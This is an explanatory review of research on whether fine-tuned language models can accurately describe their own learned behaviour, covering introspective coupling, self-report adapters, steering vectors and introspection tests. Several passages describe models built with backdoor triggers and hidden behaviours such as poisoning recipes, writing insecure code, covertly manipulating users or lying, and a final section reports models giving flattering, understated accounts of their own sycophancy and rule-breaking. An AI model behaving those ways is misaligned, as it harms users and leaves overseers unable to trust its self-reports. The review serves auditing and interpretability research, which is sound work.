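Training a model on accurate reports of its own behaviour could leave it describing an earlier version of itself. The reports are accurate when the researchers write them, but fine-tuning then changes the model, including behaviour that nobody meant to change.

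Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this mainly on Qwen3-8B. They asked the model how one part of a prompt, the cue, affected its answer. In one task, the cue is a hint such as "Hint: A" in a multiple-choice exam question, and the model has to say whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. In another, the model judges who behaved badly in stories from Reddit, and the cue is a framing instruction. The third task is about refusals, and the cue describes the user, for example as a sex-education teacher.

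The researchers recorded the original model's answers with and without the cue, wrote the correct explanations from this record, and trained the model on them. They also added a penalty for changes in behaviour:

loss = −log P(explanation) + λ · KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

The KL term measures how far the model's current answer probabilities have moved from the original ones, and λ sets how much this counts. The penalty reduced the drift without stopping it, which left cases where the old explanation was no longer true:

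| | Answer with the hint | Answer without it | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | B | It would change to B |
| Trained model | B | B | It would not change |

All the training explanations described the original model. But when the explanation true of the original model differed from the one true of the trained model, and the trained model gave one of the two, it usually gave the one true of itself. Guo and colleagues report that it did so 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for the Reddit stories and 63% for refusals. They call this "introspective coupling".

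The trained model had an advantage in explaining itself that a near-identical model could not get from studying its answers. On the exam questions, the trained model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time, while a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B, trained to explain the trained model, was right 78.5% of the time. So the trained model's accuracy isn't only a result of its behaviour having become easier to explain.

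The advantage depended on the penalty. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted much further, and the model described its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. Guo and colleagues propose that coupling needs training explanations that mostly stay true as the model changes. In an experiment that rewrote the explanations at every step, coupling appeared when at least 70% matched the model's current behaviour, and the explanations collapsed when 60% or less did.

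That threshold depends on the training setup. The researchers used five times their usual learning rate for the experiment because at the usual rate even very noisy explanations did little harm. Coupling also survived when they trained Qwen on explanations of a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, although these matched the original Qwen's only 53% of the time. Accuracy on Qwen's own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%, but the model still described itself better than it described Llama. Raising the learning rate made behaviour drift further but strengthened the coupling, the reverse of what their hypothesis predicts. They say their account of when coupling appears is incomplete.

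One test involved behaviour that the explanation training never covered. The researchers made up nonsense exam questions, such as one about the "microphase" of a "sorvian crystal specimen", and trained the model on arbitrary answers to them while also training it to explain its answers to real exam questions. As with the random weights, common sense can't help a model explain its behaviour on such questions. The model still explained its behaviour correctly 90.5% of the time on the nonsense questions it had been trained to answer, and 79.8% of the time on ones it had never seen. A second model, given the same explanation training but no nonsense questions, did no better than chance at explaining the first model's behaviour.

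Four further experiments with more realistic data gave a similar result. The researchers mixed in ordinary conversations, unusually warm replies, web text or blunt refusals. Each mixture changed the model's behaviour on the original tasks, and each time its explanations fitted the new behaviour better than the old.

In all these experiments, however, the model learned the new behaviour and the explanations at the same time. The results don't show that its explanations would stay accurate if developers changed its behaviour months later, after they had stopped training it on explanations. The ability also comes mostly from the training. With only a few worked examples in the prompt, the original model explained itself correctly in 14 to 18% of cases, though some failures came from confusion about the answer format.

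The questions also differ from lottery self-reports in that they contain the whole exam question, so the model can work out what it would answer while it explains. None of them is about whether the model tends to follow hints. A model could predict its answer to every question and still be unable to describe itself in general terms.

The type of fine-tuning also mattered. Guo and colleagues mostly retrained all of the model's weights. With LoRA on the exam questions, coupling appeared only with fairly large adapters, of rank 96 or more. (The rank sets how complicated a change the adapter can make.) Atkinson and colleagues found accurate reports with rank-8 adapters, so small adapters can support some kinds of self-report, but perhaps not this kind.

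### An adapter for each model

The other approach is to leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and train a separate adapter that makes it describe what it learned. Shenoy and colleagues train their adapter on many models with known behaviours, and a researcher can then attach it to a new model. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, instead train a new adapter for each model, using that model's own fine-tuning data.

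They assume that a learned behaviour corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activations, which fits earlier evidence that LoRA training can act like a steering vector. To find the direction, they run the model on up to 500 prompts from its fine-tuning data and on as many neutral ones, and subtract the average activations on the neutral prompts from the average on the others. They then train the adapter on 37 openings of self-reports, such as a sentence that begins by saying that a user might find something unusual in the model's replies. None of them mentions the behaviour. Training minimises

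L = L_CE + L_A + 10 · L_S

L_CE keeps the text fluent. L_A is the average of max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v)) over eight layers, where h is the model's activation and v is the behaviour direction. It keeps the idea of the behaviour active by pushing the cosine up to 0.2. L_S keeps the activations close to those of a model describing something in plain English. Without it, a model with the idea of French strongly active may start speaking French instead of saying that it speaks French.

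The test used eight fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-14B. Seven had a hidden behaviour, such as switching to French after a trigger, slipping poison into fish recipes, or answering trivia questions with obvious falsehoods. The eighth, a control, had none. The researchers asked each copy 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and used another language model to judge the answers. A question counted as a hit if at least one of its five answers described the behaviour.

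| Average over the eight models | Shenoy and colleagues' adapter | Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one correct answer | .39 | .66 |
| Answers that confidently describe a wrong behaviour | .59 | .29 |

The older adapter's scores varied widely. It scored 1.00 on a model that inserts French phrases into its replies and 0.00 on one that switches to French altogether. When Kutsyk and Zieliński retrained the phrase-inserting behaviour with different LoRA settings, the older adapter's score dropped from 1.00 to 0.10, while their own adapter stayed between 0.61 and 0.81. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know in advance whether the older adapter would score well on it.

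Counting the best of five answers makes both methods look better than a single answer would. In one set of tests on the French-switching model, 53% of questions had at least one correct answer in clear English, but only 16.6% of individual answers were correct. Researchers who already know the behaviour can spot the correct answer, but an auditor who doesn't would have to tell it apart from wrong answers, some of which are stated just as confidently.

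The human check on the automatic judge also weakens the result somewhat. By the automatic judge's labels, the older adapter produced about twice as many false descriptions as the new one. By the labels of six independent raters, it produced between 1.3 and 1.7 times as many, though it still did worse according to every rater.

The new adapter learns from activations on the fine-tuning data, so it might only summarise that data. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters for five stages of the French-switching model. At the first two stages, the model had seen French training examples but did not yet reliably switch to French, and the hit rate was at most .08. Once the model had largely learned the behaviour, the rate jumped above .50. The reports followed what the model could do, although the later models had also seen more of the data.

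Some reports went beyond the training examples. The model trained on false trivia answers also gives false answers to other kinds of question, and 420 of its 500 reports described a general tendency, such as saying untrue things. None of the older adapter's reports did. But the automatic judge made this count, and the human raters accepted only about 30% of the reports it classed as general.

Models with the adapter are no better at reporting triggers than the unaided models were. The adapter can get a model to say that it switches to French, but not to say reliably when it does so. Many otherwise correct reports included an invented condition, such as a user greeting the model in Spanish. Kutsyk and Zieliński scored only the behaviour, so their hit rates include these answers. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested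 it only on models that had learned from example answers, not on models trained by reinforcement learning.

These reports are vaguer than the attribute weights, and the model needs a lot of help to give them. Without an adapter, the models with poisoned recipes and false trivia answers never described their behaviour correctly. GPT-4o reported its random preferences without training in how to report, but its prompt named the character, listed the attributes and asked for a number for each.

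## What changes inside the model when the self-description appears?

In the lottery experiments, the model changes little internally. Training a small adapter on risky or safe choices has almost the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, whatever text the model is reading. The vector changes both which bets the model picks and how it answers questions about its attitude to risk. This evidence comes from small open models, and the vector explains one-word self-reports much better than it explains GPT-4o's detailed reports about condos and vacuum systems.

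### What an adapter adds

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers (48 in Gemma 3 12B). Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for every possible next token. Much of the computation in a layer is multiplying a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W.

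With a LoRA adapter, the result becomes:

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The researcher chooses the rank r, which is usually small, and the number α, which scales the adapter's contribution. With d = 4,000 and k = 16,000, W would contain 64 million weights and a rank-1 adapter would contain 20,000.

The easiest case to follow is rank 1, where A is a single row, B is a single column, and Ax is one number. The adapter adds α(Ax)B, which always lies along B, but its size and sign depend on the text. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore treats LoRA as steering with an adjustable strength, where A sets the strength and B the direction. An ordinary steering vector v is the same for every text, giving h = Wx + v.

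Suppose B is (2, −1), α is 1, and Ax is 3 for one text and 0.5 for another. The adapter adds (6, −3) to the first and (1, −0.5) to the second. A steering vector would add the same vector to both, such as (4, −2). An adapter of rank 64 can vary far more, because it can add a different mixture of 64 directions to each text. If it still adds nearly the same thing every time, that is evidence about what the model learned.

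### One layer is enough

Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters on the risky and safe choices, either in all of Gemma 3 12B's layers or in only one. Adapting one layer changed the self-reports as much as adapting all of them, as long as that layer was between 20 and 30. Layer 22 worked best. With rank-4 adapters, *Interim Research Report* found that adapting a single layer from about 18 to 28 was enough for the model to learn the choices, though the self-reports changed slightly less than with all layers adapted.

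Wang and colleagues then looked at the vectors that the layer-22 adapter added to the activations for the last 20 tokens of a training item about a gamble and the last 20 tokens of a passage about Nelson chasing the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. They compared the 40 vectors in pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Almost all the similarities were close to 1 in absolute value, so the adapter was pushing the activations along nearly the same line in both texts.

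Even an untrained adapter can change a model's activations in similar directions for different inputs, so this pattern is less remarkable in a trained adapter than it looks. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied the changes that adapters make in 18 models, using adapters with random, untrained weights as a control. On question-answering tasks, the change that a trained adapter made for each input had an average cosine of 0.91 with that adapter's mean change, compared with 0.84 for the random adapters. Activations for different texts probably have so much in common that almost any matrix would move them in similar directions.

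A better test is to discard the adapter, keep only the constant part, and see whether the behaviour survives. Gröger and colleagues did this by splitting the adapter's output into two parts:

ΔWx = ΔWμ + ΔW(x − μ)

ΔW is the adapter's whole update and μ is the average of x over many inputs, so the first part is the same for every text and the second varies. The constant part alone kept 85% of the improvement on the tasks. The varying part alone kept 61%, or 75% or 84% when the constant part was removed in other ways. So the constant part is usually enough, but it isn't the only thing an adapter learns. None of the tests asked a model to describe itself.

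For the lottery task, Wang and colleagues froze the model and trained a single vector instead of an adapter. They added this vector to layer 22's output at the last token before the answer. It matched or outperformed the adapters on the self-report questions. It can't have learned a different response to each item, because the same vector is added for every item.

### What the vector means

To interpret a vector, researchers can multiply it by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens. This technique, the logit lens, lists the words that the vector would promote or suppress most directly. *Interim Research Report* gives the lists for two "safe" vectors, one averaged from the safe model's adapter and one trained directly:

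| Vector | Some of the closest words | Some of the most opposed words |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged from the adapter | "cautious", "limiting", "reduced", a Chinese word for "lower" | "thrilling", "glam", "exhilarating", "overflowing" |
| Trained directly | "titleImageUrl", "KJ", the same Chinese word | "intrigue", "postage", "intoxicating", "zest" |

The first list fits the idea that training moved the model towards caution. The evidence is which words appear rather than how close they are, because all the similarities are tiny, at most about 0.1, and in a vocabulary this large a random direction would have some words almost as close.

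Many of those words are about quantity. Of Wang and colleagues' ten closest words for the safe vector, six mean something like "less" or "lower", two are about caution, and one, "clarinet", is unrelated to either. The safe option in the training items usually has the smaller top prize, so a vector meaning "go for the smaller number" would also have produced the right choices. Kocielnik and colleagues found that this kind of shortcut can have a large effect. After they removed surface cues, mostly about quantity, their vectors built from instructions to take risks in a game kept only 32% of their effect on choices, while vectors built from the models' own choices kept 74%. The opposed words favour the interpretation that the safe vector represents temperament, since "thrilling" is the opposite of cautious but not of small. The vector may well represent both quantity and temperament.

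The directly trained vector is harder to interpret, and its cosine similarity with the averaged one was only about 0.5. Two random vectors with thousands of entries would have a similarity near 0, so the two do overlap, but most of each vector is not shared. Gröger and colleagues found similar values across their 18 models. The similarity was 0.64 on tasks and 0.53 on behaviours such as answering in a given language, compared with 0.07 or less for random adapters.

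*Interim Research Report* suggests that many different directions may steer a model towards safety equally well. In support of this, Gröger and colleagues could rotate a trained vector by up to 34 degrees and keep at least 90% of its effect, and blends of two vectors from separate training runs typically worked about as well as either one. If these vectors do act on the model's concept of caution, that concept is better described as a range of directions than as a single one.

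### A concept that the model already had

Wang and colleagues propose an explanation they call a "fuzzy hypothesis". The base model already represents the trait internally, and many of its circuits use this representation. Training finds a vector that pushes the activations towards the representation. This changes everything that depends on it, including answers to questions that were never in the training data.

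In the meme question, B is the gamble. By the time the model reaches the last token, its attention mechanism has copied forward information about both memes from earlier positions. At layer 22, the trained vector pushes the activations towards risk. The remaining layers, which training didn't change, combine this push with the information that B is the gamble and give the letter B a higher score.

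Since the researchers shuffled the letters, the frozen model must work out which option is risky and which letter labels it. This is probably the best argument for the first half of the hypothesis. The model must have had some feature that separates the two kinds of option before training, even if that feature is closer to "biggest prize" than to "risk".

When a researcher asks the same model whether it prefers risk or safety, the vector pushes the activations towards risk again. The later layers now score two words instead of two letters, and the push raises the score for "risk". The model doesn't have to examine how it chooses between memes, so this account fits the common-cause reading, although *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the same result as a sign of introspection.

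The weak point of the hypothesis is easier to see with a little algebra. For a small vector v, the changes in the two answers are approximately

change in choice ≈ g₁ · v

change in self-report ≈ g₂ · v

where g₁ shows how sensitive the score gap between the risky and the safe letter is to each activation, and g₂ shows the same for the gap between "risk" and "safety". Training only makes g₁ · v large. The self-report follows if g₁ and g₂ have a large component in common and v lies along it, which is what it would mean for both answers to depend on one concept of risk. If they have little in common, training could find a vector that changes the choices and leaves the self-report alone.

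*Interim Research Report* tested whether self-report happens in a different part of the network by adding the averaged vector at each layer in turn, at many strengths. The researchers used four sets of ten questions: held-out lottery items, risky choices in a new format, self-report questions, and the self-report questions reworded to leave out "you". They found no sign of a separate location for self-report, since the vector had an effect at roughly the same layers in all four sets. Removing "you" made little difference to the answers.

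A commenter on the post objected that the vector might combine a change in behaviour with a weaker change in awareness, and that both could act at the same layers. They also thought the reworded questions were hardly different, since "which is better, safety or risk?" is still a question about general attitude. The researcher who replied agreed that the evidence isn't conclusive, but pointed out that the four sets contain different questions, so the effect sizes can't be compared directly.

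### Why training finds a constant push

An adapter can respond differently to each text, but it ends up shifting the model's activations in much the same direction for all of them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues offer a reason in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). If every training example has the same theme, the model can lower its training loss by keeping the theme active all the time, without learning when it is relevant.

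Researchers tested the idea on three small models fine-tuned on documents containing false facts. They ran each model with its activations along the constant direction replaced by those of the base model. The models then predicted their training documents less well. Two of the three predicted ordinary web text better, as one would expect if the constant push along this direction is a form of overfitting.

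The push was visible on text unrelated to the training. One of their models had learned to give risky financial advice. They compared its activations on the first few tokens of random web pages with the base model's, and the difference corresponded to words such as "stocks" and "investments".

A constant vector can apparently switch on an ability the model already has, but does much less to create one. Gröger and colleagues compared adapters with constant vectors at several stages of OLMo-2-7B's pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, an adapter could teach the model to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while a constant vector worked for only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the two were about equal. This is evidence for Wang and colleagues' hypothesis from a quite different kind of task.

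The constant push also appears without LoRA. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers added a steering vector to one model and trained a second model on its outputs, which were only sequences of numbers. The second model's activations shifted along the same vector. The shift also appeared when they retrained all of the second model's weights, although the trait carried over less strongly.

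### A constant push can have conditional effects

A fixed vector can make a model take risks in some contexts and not others. Wang and colleagues also trained one on the backdoor task, in which the model should take risks only if the prompt contains a trigger. They always added the vector at the last token, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger, and the model still behaved correctly on almost all the unseen items.

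Wang and colleagues tentatively explain the backdoor through attention. At each position, the model computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" at every earlier position. Where they match well, it copies another vector, the "value", from the earlier position. The values at the trigger's position may happen to point towards risk. The vector added to steer the model could change the last token's query so that it matches the trigger's key. The model would then copy those values only when the trigger is present. To test this, they put the base model's queries back into the steered model, and the backdoor stopped working.

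These same models could not report having a backdoor, which is consistent with the shared-concept hypothesis. The trained vector in this case would mean something like "look for the trigger", which need not be close to any concept the model uses to answer questions about backdoors.

### Even smaller adapters

Bozoukov and colleagues went down to rank 1 in a single layer and added two tasks whose training data wasn't forced-choice. In one, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B learned to write insecure code. In the other, Gemma 2 27B learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which it steers a conversation to make the other player say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring", without noticing the manipulation. Afterwards the researchers asked the models questions such as how secure their code is, or which word they want the user to say.

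They also replaced each adapter with a steering vector, in two ways. For the first, they ran the model with and without the adapter and recorded the difference in activations at the last 20 token positions:

Δhᵢ = h(LoRA)ᵢ − h(base)ᵢ

They took the first principal component of these differences, the single direction that accounts for most of them, and added a multiple of it to the base model. For the second, they trained a vector directly to make the target answers from the training data as probable as possible. The table gives the share of answers they classed as self-aware, meaning the answer matched the trained behaviour.

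| What they added to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | .85 | .66 | .56 |
| Rank-32 adapter, all layers | 1.00 | .82 | .72 | .68 |
| Principal component | 1.00 | .76 | .64 | .53 |
| Directly trained vector | 1.00 | .87 | .66 | .61 |

A single vector reproduces nearly all of the rank-1 adapter's effect in every column. This is not very surprising, since everything a rank-1 adapter adds to its layer already lies along B. The comparison with the large adapter is more informative. Using the large adapter makes no difference for risk or code, but it raises the word game scores by 6 points for "ring" and 12 for "spring". The rank-1 scores are from the best layer for each task, which is layer 19 for risk, layer 6 for code and layer 16 for the word game.

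Of everything in the table, the word game comes closest to a report that goes beyond a general attitude, and it has the lowest scores. It is hard to say how low they are without scores for the base models. One question offers ten words, including "ring", so a model that picked at random would be right a tenth of the time.

### Is self-awareness specific to each domain?

Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that models have a separate form of self-awareness for each domain. They trained the same Qwen model on risky choices and on insecure code, then compared the resulting vectors. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, and most were close to 0. The risk vectors made the model give the "self-aware" answer to only 18 to 22% of the questions about code, and the code vectors produced that answer even less often on the questions about risk.

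A simpler explanation is that one vector encodes risk and the other encodes insecure code, and neither encodes awareness. Vectors for unrelated traits should be nearly at right angles. The transfer test has the same problem, because it counts a model steered with the code vector as lacking self-awareness if the model doesn't call itself risk-seeking. That model has not learned to gamble, so it may be describing itself correctly.

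The researchers also removed from the risk vectors the part they shared with the code vectors, and risk self-reports stayed at .92 or above. This test adds little evidence beyond the similarities, because even at a similarity of −0.27, the largest in magnitude in the table, removing the shared part would shorten a vector by only about 4%.

The results are evidence against a general awareness component that fine-tuning strengthens whatever the task, because such a component would be part of both vectors and make them similar. A general component could still exist in the base model, where training would not need to change it. Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter to make models describe many different behaviours, which would be odd if the ability to report were entirely separate for each domain.

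Another useful check would be to measure how similar two risk vectors are to each other. When Wang and colleagues retrained a vector for the same hidden function with different random seeds, the resulting vectors were not very similar. If the same is true of risk vectors, a similarity near 0 isn't good evidence that two vectors mean different things.

### Evidence against a single concept of risk

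Under the shared-concept hypothesis, choices and self-reports depend on the same representation. Kocielnik and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that in an untrained chat model they mostly don't. In four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the vectors that changed choices were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-reports. A vector kept between 92 and 102% of its effect after the researchers removed everything it shared with the other kind. By combining the two kinds, they could make a model report more appetite for risk while taking less, or the reverse, in 69 to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

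The g₁ and g₂ from the algebra above seem to have little in common in these models. Yet a steering vector trained only on lottery choices also changes the self-reports. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen a link that is weak in the base model. An adapter could do this, but a steering vector doesn't change any weights, so it can only use links that already exist.

The difference may lie in how the researchers obtained the vectors. Kocielnik and colleagues extracted theirs from activations, and Gröger and colleagues found that extracted vectors work much less well than trained ones. On their nine behaviours, trained vectors scored .68 and the best extracted ones .17. The choice vectors also came from a single game and barely worked in the other. The lottery items cover memes, galaxies and investments, so a vector has to work across many subjects to fit them. That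 might favour a more general direction, which self-reports also depend on. Cocola's purely numerical lotteries produced noisy self-reports, which fits this explanation, but no experiment here tests it directly.

### Where the preference is stored

A single push towards risk can't explain reports about a hundred different shoppers. Atkinson and colleagues examined this harder case in Qwen3-32B, where accurate reports appeared long after accurate choices. They compared an early version of the model with a later one by switching off the adapter a few layers at a time. The later version's behaviour changed five or six layers earlier in the network. The information about preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers, perhaps where the model's reporting circuits can use it.

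If the location of the information matters, forcing it into early layers should make self-reports more accurate. Qwen3-14B could not report its preferences when Atkinson and colleagues trained adapters in all 40 layers. When they trained adapters in only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model chose nearly as well and its reports were much more accurate.

They then built 32 matched pairs of models, each pair trained on one new character, and estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the models with accurate reports, contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the models with inaccurate reports, contributions to reporting still peaked at layer 38, but contributions to choosing peaked at layer 49, too late in the network to affect layer 38. The similarity between the two contribution patterns averaged .34 in the accurate models and .08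 in the inaccurate ones.

Researchers tested whether this overlap was causal by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, then testing the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. So models that report well use some of the same parts for choosing and reporting, even when what they learned is too complicated to be explained by a single push towards risk. However, the two groups' similarity scores overlap, and some accurate models scored low, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is wrong.

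These results may also explain an oddity in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Besides the lotteries, they trained the model on hidden functions, such as 3x + 2, and on hidden cities, as in *Connecting the Dots*. With adapters in every layer, the model could almost never describe the function or name the city. With an adapter only in layer 2, it could often describe the function, and with one only in layer 15, it had some success naming the city. Wang and colleagues think that the larger adapters overfitted. Atkinson and colleagues' results suggest a more specific form of overfitting, in which training that can change every layer may store the answer late in the network, where it helps with little beyond the training format.

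### How far the account reaches

For hidden functions and cities, the steering-vector account describes single-layer training, which researchers chose because it worked. The more usual practice of adapting all layers failed on these tasks. For risk, both kinds of training succeed, but Wang and colleagues analysed the added vectors only in single-layer adapters. An adapter in every layer may produce the same self-reports in a more complicated way.

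Some training doesn't reduce to a usable vector. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes a rank-1 adapter that recovered 73 to 90% of the benefit of full fine-tuning on reasoning problems. When the researchers used the adapter's directions as steering vectors, the results were inconclusive. The vectors had no visible effect until they were more than 50 times the size of normal activations, and then the model mostly kept interrupting itself to reconsider.

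The self-reports that a vector explains are also very short. These experiments don't test whether a vector that pushes a model towards risk would make it write an accurate paragraph about its attitude to gambling.

The constant push may also depend on how narrow the training data is. When Minder and colleagues added one ordinary web text for every ten training documents, the traces in the activations became much weaker, and with two web texts per document they almost disappeared. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. The lottery data is very narrow, since every question rewards the same preference. If a developer taught a model this preference as a small part of a larger training run, the constant push towards risk might not develop, and the self-description might not appear either.

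## Is the model reporting on itself, or has its talk shifted in general?

A general shift in how the model talks would explain the findings on one-word answers about risk, though researchers haven't ruled out that the model also draws on its own state. The evidence is clearer for tendencies that nobody set out to train. Models describe their own tendencies of this kind much as they would describe any AI assistant's, and the descriptions fit other models about as well as they fit the models giving them.

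### What each reading predicts

When a model describes itself as risk-seeking, the description may be based on the state that produces its choices (the introspective reading), or training may have changed both its choices and the way it talks (the common-cause reading).

Plunkett and colleagues raise this question about the lottery result and leave it open for their own findings. They accept that fine-tuning on the choices may, as a side effect, have disposed GPT-4o to report its attribute weights accurately without introspection.

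The two readings lead to different expectations in other tests:

| Test | Introspective reading | Common-cause reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about risk without mentioning the model | The answer changes less than the self-report | The answer may change just as much |
| Change the behaviour in some other way | The self-report follows the behaviour | The self-report may not follow |
| Ask about tendencies that nobody trained | The model can report these too | No reason to expect accuracy |
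| Give an outsider the same information | The model describes itself better than the outsider does | The outsider may do as well |

### Lindsey's argument for privileged access

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic makes the most direct claim for introspection, that the lottery result "requires the models to use their privileged access to their own internals". The paper doesn't explain why. The reasoning is presumably that the prompt contains no gambles and no training text calls the model risk-seeking, so the information must come from the model's weights and activations, which an outsider answering the same question wouldn't have access to.

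Everything a model outputs depends on its weights and activations. This would be true of its self-descriptions even if training had only changed how it talks in general, so the dependence is weak evidence that the model is reporting on itself.

Lindsey's definition of introspection is stricter and has four conditions. The model's description of its state must be accurate. The description must also depend causally on that state, a condition Lindsey calls grounding. This influence must be internal, so it doesn't count if the model infers its state from its earlier output, as anyone else could. Finally, the model must represent the fact about its state internally before putting it into words.

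Lottery self-reports are usually accurate, and the models give them without seeing their earlier choices. Whether the reports are grounded depends on what "risk-seeking" refers to. If it refers to the vector that training adds, they are grounded, because changing the vector changes the report. If it refers to the tendency to pick gambles, the report may not depend on it, because the vector could produce the choices and the report separately.

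The fourth condition is harder still. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model's neurons so that it tends to say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" and ends with "love" because of the stimulation. Its sentence is true, but the model had not recognised anything about itself before finishing it. A lottery model is in much the same position when it has to answer in one word while a vector raises the score for "risk".

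In the experiments, Lindsey tried to avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers the added concept wouldn't directly supply. One experiment added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the activations of several Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. A vector for capitals might make words about shouting more probable, but there is no obvious reason for it to make "yes" more probable. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It did so before writing anything about the concept that it could have used to infer the answer.

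In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model's reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said the word was an accident. If Lindsey had added the concept of bread to its activations before the forced reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for choosing it. Adding the concept after the reply had no such effect, so the model seems to have relied on its earlier internal state.

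These results are better evidence of introspection than the lottery result, because the answers go beyond the injected concept. A comparable question for a lottery model would be whether its attitude to risk has changed. The closest test so far is probably by Shenoy and colleagues, who asked trained models what was unusual about themselves. The models mostly failed without a special adapter, but they were small, and Claude Opus 4.1 may be more capable.

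Lindsey also distinguishes introspection from self-modelling, which is knowing how one would respond to a given situation. Privileged access to its own learned concepts can make a model better than other models at predicting its own answers, but Lindsey does not count this as introspection. By the same standard, a lottery model could have privileged access to its concept of risk without introspecting.

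### Questions without "you"

In the lottery rerun on Gemma 3 12B, removing the word "you" from the questions changed the answers little, although it should matter if the model is reporting on itself. The risk vector also affected choices and self-reports at roughly the same layers. Its effect on self-reports may have come at slightly later layers, but so did its effect on the questions without "you" and on lottery questions in a new format. The delay may therefore come from the unfamiliar format rather than a separate step of self-examination.

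Both results fit the common-cause reading, but one of the researchers conceded that they are not conclusive. The self-report questions closely resemble the trained behaviour, and the researcher planned to try a setting where the two are less alike. Even when a question doesn't contain "you", a model might use its own preference to answer it.

Asking the model about someone else would be more informative. If the copy trained on risky choices also describes a typical AI assistant or a typical accountant as preferring risk, its talk has shifted in general. If it describes only itself this way, training has at least linked the trait to the model's representation of itself.

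### Asking about AI agents in general

Blandfort and Pawar made this kind of comparison on a large scale in *Strangers to Themselves*, for tendencies they had not trained into the models. Their nine tests of behaviour covered subjects including demographic bias, exam knowledge, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's booking rules.

Each test has several conditions. In the sycophancy test, a model answers an exam question correctly and a user insists that another answer is right. The researchers measure how often the model gives in, treating each exam subject as a separate condition. They then ask the model to predict these rates, for example by asking in how many out of 100 such situations it would change its answer. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across conditions, and a model that always predicts the same rate scores zero.

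Six of the study's twelve model entries are small or medium-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off. As a control, the researchers asked each model about "capable AI agents in general". For a second control, they replaced the model's own answers with what the other models predicted about themselves.

| What the models saw | Predictions about themselves | Predictions about AI agents in general | Other models' predictions about themselves |
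|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance, so even with the exact items, asking a model about itself worked no better than asking about AI agents in general.

Averaging many predictions cancels some of their errors, so the 0.35 doesn't mean that any one model predicts another better than that model predicts itself. It is fairer to compare each model's own answers with its own behaviour and with that of other models. With the exact items, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, respectively.

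A model can only show self-knowledge where it differs from other models. Models mostly struggle with the same exam subjects, and only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam knowledge was specific to one model, so that test could detect almost no self-knowledge. For breaking the airline's rules, about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, yet self-reports scored 0.01, or 0.11 when models were shown the exact test items. But that test had only seven conditions, and even when shown the items, a model saw just the start of a long conversation.

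Blandfort and Pawar found a faint sign of self-knowledge. After they removed what the other models' behaviour already predicted, a model's self-predictions based on the exact items still correlated with its behaviour at 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). This could reflect self-knowledge, or the model may have interpreted the items differently from the other models.

They also let models read records of past behaviour. A model that saw its own measured rates on other conditions scored 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record, scored 0.28. The six smaller models also read each other's records, and they did no better with their own.

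The general questions still described the situation to "you", so a model could have imagined its own response and presented it as a view of AI agents. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions without "you" and tried them on the six smaller models. Questions about the model itself then scored 0.07, and questions about a typical assistant scored 0.06. With the exact items, the scores were 0.37 and 0.38. As in the lottery experiment, there was no sign that the models had a special source of information about themselves.

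### A flattering bias

The word "you" did change how high the predictions were. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On exam knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted a higher rate for themselves. The lower predictions were partly due to models often denying the behaviour altogether. In the rewording experiment, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the researchers changed only the subject of the final question. The answers about "you" look like statements of policy ("I would not"), while the others look like estimates.

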